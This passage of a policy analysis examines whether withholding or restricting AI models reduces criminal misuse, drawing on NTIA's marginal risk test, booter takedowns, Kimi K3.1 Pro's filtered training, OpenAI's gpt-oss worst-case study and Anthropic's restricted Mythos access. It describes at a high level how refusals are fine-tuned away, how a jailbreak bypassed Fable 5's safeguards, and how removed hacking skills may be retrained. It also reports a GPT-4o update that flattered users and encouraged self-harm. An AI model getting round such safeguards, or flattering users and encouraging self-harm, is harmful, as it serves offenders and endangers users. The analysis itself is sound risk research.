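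Kapoor and colleagues applied the marginal risk test to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They found considerable marginal risk for fake intimate images, because people could fine-tune open-weight models to depict a particular person and easily get around any safeguards. That judgment has held up well. They found low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models this way and defenders could use the same tools. This was reasonable in February 2024, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open-weight models can now be used to turn published security fixes into working exploits, so the risk would need a new assessment today.

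The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, used a similar test in a July 2024 report to the White House. NTIA counts a risk from open-weight models as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies or smaller AI models, and from the open-weight models already released. Inkwell shows how demanding this test is. A model with 7 billion parameters can write a fake invoice, so NTIA would not count a new model's ability to do the same as a marginal risk.

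According to the NTIA (2024) fact sheet, the agency recommends monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions. NTIA acknowledged that it had little evidence, and Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that measuring marginal risks and benefits "is extremely difficult". NTIA also warned that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when a restriction would be much less effective.

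*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. It also argues that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow. DeepSeek-R1's stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who could jailbreak it, and later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further. A fairer test would remove the refusals from the new model and its rivals before comparing them, because a committed offender would remove them too.

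### Whether small steps add up

Judging each release against the last can let total risk rise a long way without any release failing the test. For example, a rule might allow a release if it raises offenders' success rate by no more than 3 percentage points over the best model already available. Starting from 45%, five releases in a row could comply, at 48%, 51%, 54%, 57% and 60%, adding 15 points in total. If the rule compared every model with the original 45%, only the first would pass.

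Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also worry about a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models. At that time, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allowed the companies to lower their safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. OpenAI added that it would stay more protective than the rival and announce the change.

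The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection more bluntly, arguing that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps, and that if ten developers each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. The post is mainly about AI causing human extinction. A commenter replied that risks from several developers overlap, because once one model is enough to cause a disaster, another adds much less. The author conceded that part of the post's arithmetic was too naive.

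For crime, the switching argument depends mainly on this overlap, because a second model adds little for an offender who already has an equally good one. But it does not answer the objection about small steps, because each model in the 3-point example is better than the last, so the increases add up.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" but notes that a fixed baseline could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the example, the company that wanted to release the 51% model would have to hold it back, and offenders might get an equivalent from a competitor anyway. The association's members have an obvious interest in making this argument. It correctly describes one company's choice, but every company can make the same argument.

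Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a case that fits both views. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability, so criminals would soon have had a substitute if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. But releasing gpt-oss also added to the existing models that developers could compare their later releases with.

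*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the models already available. Reporting both comparisons would resolve part of the disagreement. If offenders in the example would succeed 20% of the time without AI, the last model raises their success rate by 40 percentage points over the first baseline and 3 over the second. A legislator deciding whether AI crime has become intolerable needs the first figure, while a company deciding whether its own release will change anything needs the second.

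Some critics would rely less on comparisons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. NTIA uses the marginal test but also says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Williams and colleagues add a legal analogy. In it, a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each one liable. Similarly, a developer could be right that a crime would have happened anyway and still bear some responsibility for it.

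### Whether blocked offenders really switch

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades under the name displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder in particular situations, for example by securing buildings. It found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, it found the opposite, and crime also fell among places or targets that the project did not cover. In the 13 studies with enough data to work out an overall result, the displaced crime tended to be smaller than the reduction.

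Offenders therefore often give up when blocked, and the assumption that they will all switch is probably wrong for crime in general. The review is a weaker guide to AI models because most of the research concerns movement between places. A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to learn its streets, but changing base models can be much easier for a seller with gateway software.

DDoS-for-hire sites, or booters, are a closer parallel. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month to customers who often have little technical skill.

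*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of police action against booters. On December 14, 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters. Twenty-five of the booters came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% less traffic. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered after about six weeks. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the seizures had minimal effect on the number of attacks.

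Most customers did not follow their old booter to its new address, yet the attacks recovered. New, smaller booters seem to explain part of the recovery. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

Even a short interruption can prevent many attacks. One network of sensors recorded a fall from about 45,000 attacks a week to 25,000 after the first wave. If the full drop had lasted six weeks, there would have been 120,000 fewer attacks. The effect of the police action was probably smaller, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

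The researchers also logged visits to the seized sites. About 75% of the 653,107 internet addresses connected to only one, possibly because many customers knew of no alternative. But the log covered only seized sites and decoys run by British police, so someone who went straight to a surviving booter would look the same as someone who gave up.

The effect of a seizure also depends on which part of the business the police take away. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) examines an earlier seizure of 15 booter web addresses. Within three days, one booter's replacement site was among the world's million most visited. The machines that amplify the attacks stayed online, so other booters could keep using them. Seizing Kriminal's website would similarly leave all of its base models available to the next seller. Withholding a base model could do more, because it would affect every service that would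 have used it.

British police had longer-lasting success by discouraging customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, they spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

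### Where the comparison with models fails

Unlike a booter, which police can seize a second time, a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

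Users can also pass copies to each other, and Mistral published Mixtral through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which supports open release, accepts that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if its dangerous capabilities are discovered only after release.

Publishing a dangerous model is a harder mistake to correct than withholding a harmless one, because a company can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. When the evidence is poor, waiting therefore has a benefit that the delay formula leaves out.

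The harm from releasing a model depends on how soon someone else would have published an equal one. If a rival is certain to do so in six months, releasing this one brings the harm forward by six months, which adds 900 successes in the original example. If nobody else would have published one for three years, the release adds 5,400. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular with offenders for at least two years, so the longer period is plausible.

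The models that offenders could switch to also usually improve over time, unlike a burglar's second-choice street, which is probably no more profitable a year later. Even if a study found little switching six weeks after a model disappeared, many more offenders could have switched after a year.

The switching argument is also partly self-fulfilling. Each open-weight release permanently improves criminals' next-best option, so the next model adds less to what they can already do and is easier to justify releasing.

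### Who switches easily

Williams and colleagues argue that to switch models, an offender has to know about the alternative and be able to change to it easily. Professional sellers usually meet both conditions, as do resellers who already pool accounts from several AI companies. But someone who can switch may not bother to, and WolfGPT's seller did not after OpenAI retired the tool's base model.

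Offenders who make sexual images would lose more by switching models, because they would have to replace their LoRAs. Beginners who struggle with basic setup might not manage to install an open-weight model if they lost access to a commercial one.

Skilled intruders can change models quickly, but the substitute may be much worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The benefit of withholding a model from them comes almost entirely from this gap in capability and lasts only until the gap closes.

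People who give up altogether matter more than their numbers suggest. Return to the 1,000 monthly attempts and suppose that 300 come from people who would do nothing without the stronger model, while the other 700 come from people who would use the weaker one. The successes avoided each month are

0.60 × 300 + 0.15 × 700 = 285

That is nearly twice the 150 in the original example. The people who give up make 30% of the attempts but account for 63% of the benefit.

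*Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the booter researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that even if the market survived, it would be a win if booters went from being casual tools for teenagers and gamers to niche services for committed criminals. This reasoning applies best to crimes that attract casual offenders, such as making sexual deepfakes of classmates. It applies much less to extortion gangs, who have money at stake and good reason to look for another model.

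## What happened when a model or a capability was withheld

OpenAI retired its Davinci models on January 4, 2024, and three known criminal services lost the model they ran on, which unintentionally tested the switching argument. Since then, companies have also deliberately withheld models or particular capabilities. Almost no one has measured crime before and after these changes, so most of the evidence concerns what a model can do or whether a service stayed online.

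### The Davinci retirement

OpenAI was replacing old products and, as far as anyone knows, was not trying to stop crime. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT were still down that March, although their sellers had plenty of substitutes.

Criminal services often fail for other reasons, though. Lin and colleagues had samples of nine services, and two of the six that did not use Davinci had also gone offline by then. If five of the nine had failed at random, all three Davinci services would have been among them about 12% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the retirement ended the services. The source code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT is much better evidence, because it called models that no longer existed.

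DarkGPT's seller charged by use and so had a reason to make repairs, unlike the sellers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, who had already collected their money. That incentive was probably weak, though. At 78 cents for 50 messages, even 10,000 messages would have brought in only $156. A service with that little income may close permanently over a problem that a serious business would fix quickly.

WolfGPT and Evil-GPT also came as source code, so a buyer who could program could have connected a copy to another model. Nobody knows how many did, or how many customers moved to a competitor. New services kept appearing, and sellers advertised Xanthorox and a new WormGPT in October 2024. But nobody measured the total use of such tools before and after the retirement. Use could have dropped for a few weeks, as DDoS attacks did after the first booter seizures, or not at all.

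### Kimi K3.1 Pro's filtered training

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro but withheld one skill, finding and exploiting software flaws, at which the model had become steadily better during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

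Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, a comparison that companies rarely publish. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. The model received the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

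| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points. Without them, it would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so the cuts removed about 17% of that gain. But they also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

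An offender who would have used the unfiltered Kimi could switch to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and lose 4.8 points instead of 9.5. If switching takes no money or effort, 4.8 points is the unfiltered model's marginal uplift on this test. The cuts kept K3.1 Pro below V4.1-Flash, so on this test its release added nothing for an offender who already had DeepSeek's model.

Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight model to surpass all existing models in cybersecurity, which is a narrower aim than preventing crime. It says K3.1 Pro is less capable in this area than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a sensible limit for a developer to set, but it offers less protection against offenders whose requests the closed models refuse.

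Scores on this test also don't measure harm. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the unfiltered model's 90.5% in three attempts would mean about 54% per attempt, and the filtered model's 81% would mean about 43%. The filtered model would then need four or five attempts to reach 90.5%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again, so the filtered model might need many more. But an attacker can make those extra attempts on a private copy of the software without any victim noticing.

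The test also covers only one step of a crime. The cuts could prevent many attacks if K3.1 Pro now fails on the flaws criminals most want to exploit, or none if those criminals were going to use a different model.

### Whether retraining restores a lost skill

Someone could train K3.1 Pro further to restore the skill Moonshot removed. Its weights have been public only since November 4, 2026, and no one seems to have published a test of this yet. Experiments on other models suggest that how well this works depends heavily on when the developer removed the skill.

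Removing a skill from a finished model works badly. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as skill in one programming language. None of their methods was both selective and durable. Even when they removed the language cleanly, very little retraining restored at least half of the lost performance.

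Keeping the material out of the original training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that safeguards added after training can give way in a few hundred steps, and that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing.

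In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training instead of only filtering out medical text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered data.

K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is probably easier to restore than these results suggest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training. The model still solves 81% of the tasks, so retraining would only have to improve an existing skill. Hacking is also harder to isolate than biology, because exploits depend heavily on the ordinary programming ability that Moonshot kept. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

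Size is a more practical obstacle. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and K3.1 Pro is similar in size. Few small-time offenders could run such a model, let alone retrain it, but one well-equipped group could retrain it and share the result with everyone else.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with models already available (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with real expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equivalent from scratch.

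The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. For hacking, the researchers then trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They tested it on harder puzzles and on five simulated networks, where it had to carry out an attack in several steps.

The hacking training made hardly any difference. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks. Removing gpt-oss's refusals did not help on the hacking tests because the original model had never refused them. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

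Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that many failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

Biology training had a larger effect. The retrained model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models tested, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

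OpenAI inferred that releasing the model would add little risk. Its Safety Advisory Group also concluded that even the retrained version did not reach "High" capability in either field, a label the company uses for models that could significantly expand existing routes to severe harm.

That inference is stronger for biology than for crime. In biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They did not retrain those models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. For hacking, they compared it only with o3, so the study does not establish how much gpt-oss added to the free hacking tools that offenders could already run in private. An offender could pay to use o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests, but OpenAI could monitor the requests and close the account.

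A model can be useful for ordinary crime even if it falls far short of "High". OpenAI retrained only the larger gpt-oss model. Within three weeks of the models' release, the university team that built PromptLock had used the smaller one to write working ransomware scripts.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for "High" biological and chemical capability in advance, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check how close the retrained model came to meeting them.

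The study gives evidence that mild filtering of training data may not be enough to limit a model's skill in a subject. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic has tried to keep its strongest hacking model from most people while selling the same underlying model to everyone. It began restricting access in April 2026, when it gave about 150 organizations a preview of Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers.

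Fable 5 had safeguards that sent questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the redirected questions would be harmless. Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5. By November, organizations doing security or biomedical work could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2 through verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

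An offender who wants Mythos's abilities can pose as a defender, steal a defender's account or try to get past Fable's safeguards. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique for bypassing those safeguards prompted US export controls, and both models became unavailable for a time but were back by July 1. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier, a program that screens requests, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

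That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence about others. Even a 1% failure rate could matter to someone persistent, because 100 attempts, if independent, would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But on a hosted model, 99 blocked requests also give the provider good reason to close the account.

We can learn almost nothing about crime from the interruption in June. It lasted at most 22 days, offenders had had little time to build anything on Fable 5, and nobody seems to have published measurements of attacks before and after it.

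In August, Z.ai's free GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos at finding software flaws, about two months after Mythos 5 came out and four months after the preview, but it was still far behind at exploiting them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Mythos 5 at both. The best substitute was therefore another commercial model, whose maker could also refuse requests and ban users who broke its rules.

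The gap was wide on long attacks too. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network in July. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for top American models. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

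These scores do not show whether smaller open-weight models could have found the same flaws as Mythos. A fair test would give each model a whole program, including the code without flaws, and count false alarms as well as discoveries. A test that showed a small model only the faulty lines would be much easier, because deciding where to look is a large part of the work. GLM-5.3's result makes it likely that free models could have found at least some of the flaws by August.

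The best evidence for restricting Mythos is the work defenders did with the extra time, such as Mozilla's security fixes in April. Attackers' known use of zero-days still rose in August. That does not mean the restriction failed, because attackers had other models and the rise might have been steeper if anyone could have bought Mythos.

A rival might also copy a restricted model's abilities by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable to improve Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, Fable's safeguards may have limited how much hacking ability K3 gained, because the weaker Opus model would have answered many of the hacking questions. That could help explain why K3 lagged so far behind in cyberattacks, though Moonshot's own training data and methods could also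 account for the gap.

### Comparing the kinds of withholding

Not releasing a model, giving access to it in stages, banning accounts and filtering training data stop different people, and some of these measures are much easier to correct than others.

| Kind | Whom it affects | Main way around it | Can the maker tighten it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Everyone outside the company | A rival's model | Already complete |
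| Staged access | Everyone the maker has not vetted | False or stolen identity, or a jailbreak of the public version | Yes |
| Account bans | Offenders the maker has noticed | A new account, reseller or provider | Yes |
| Filtered training data in an open-weight model | Every user | Retraining, or a rival's model | Only in the next model |

Not releasing a model is the most complete barrier to criminal use, but the hardest to evaluate. Researchers can't observe the crimes that offenders would have committed with a model they never had, so they can only estimate the number from what offenders did with other models. The period before Fable 5's launch came close to withholding a model completely, because for about two months nobody outside the preview had authorized access to a Mythos model.

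There is more evidence about account bans, and it is not very encouraging. Google disabled the accounts it had linked to Xanthorox, but the service may have kept running on other companies' products. When Lin and colleagues reported malicious projects to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, Poe asked for the projects' names and FlowGPT did not reply. By the end of the study, 38 of the 125 projects on Poe (30%) had disappeared, compared with 10 of the 73 on FlowGPT (14%).

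Poe's response to Lin and colleagues' reports might account for about 21 of its 38 removals, if FlowGPT's figure reflects how often such projects disappear anyway. This is a guess, because the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports caused the removals. XXXGPT's demonstration copy stayed on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024 despite breaking the platform's rules.

One advantage of bans is that a company can keep issuing them, although it may have to find many accounts. Forkast mentions an accusation by Anthropic that involved about 24,000 accounts.

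Of these measures, only filtering still has an effect after people download a model. It reaches offenders who would never open an account, but it also takes the skill away from defenders. How much it achieves depends on what else is available. Stable Diffusion 2's filter had little effect because offenders could keep using version 1.5, which already did what they wanted. A hacker would lose much more capability by going back to an older model, since Kimi K3 solved only a third of the tasks. Moonshot's cuts were less useful because of DeepSeek's competing model instead.

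Staged access can keep a capability available to defenders, but each new customer adds another way for it to leak. If, hypothetically, each of 150 organizations had a 1% chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 78%. The provider could cut off the stolen account once it noticed the theft. Staged access can also be combined with training methods. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that produces two models, one with the risky capability for trusted users and one without it.

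Staged access can also come before an open release. Casper and colleagues recommend it as a way to watch for unexpected uses while plans can still change. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API for 12 days before the weights became public. The company could have spotted some misuse in its logs during that time, but outside investigators took months to report the two later WormGPTs, and by then nobody could have recalled the model.
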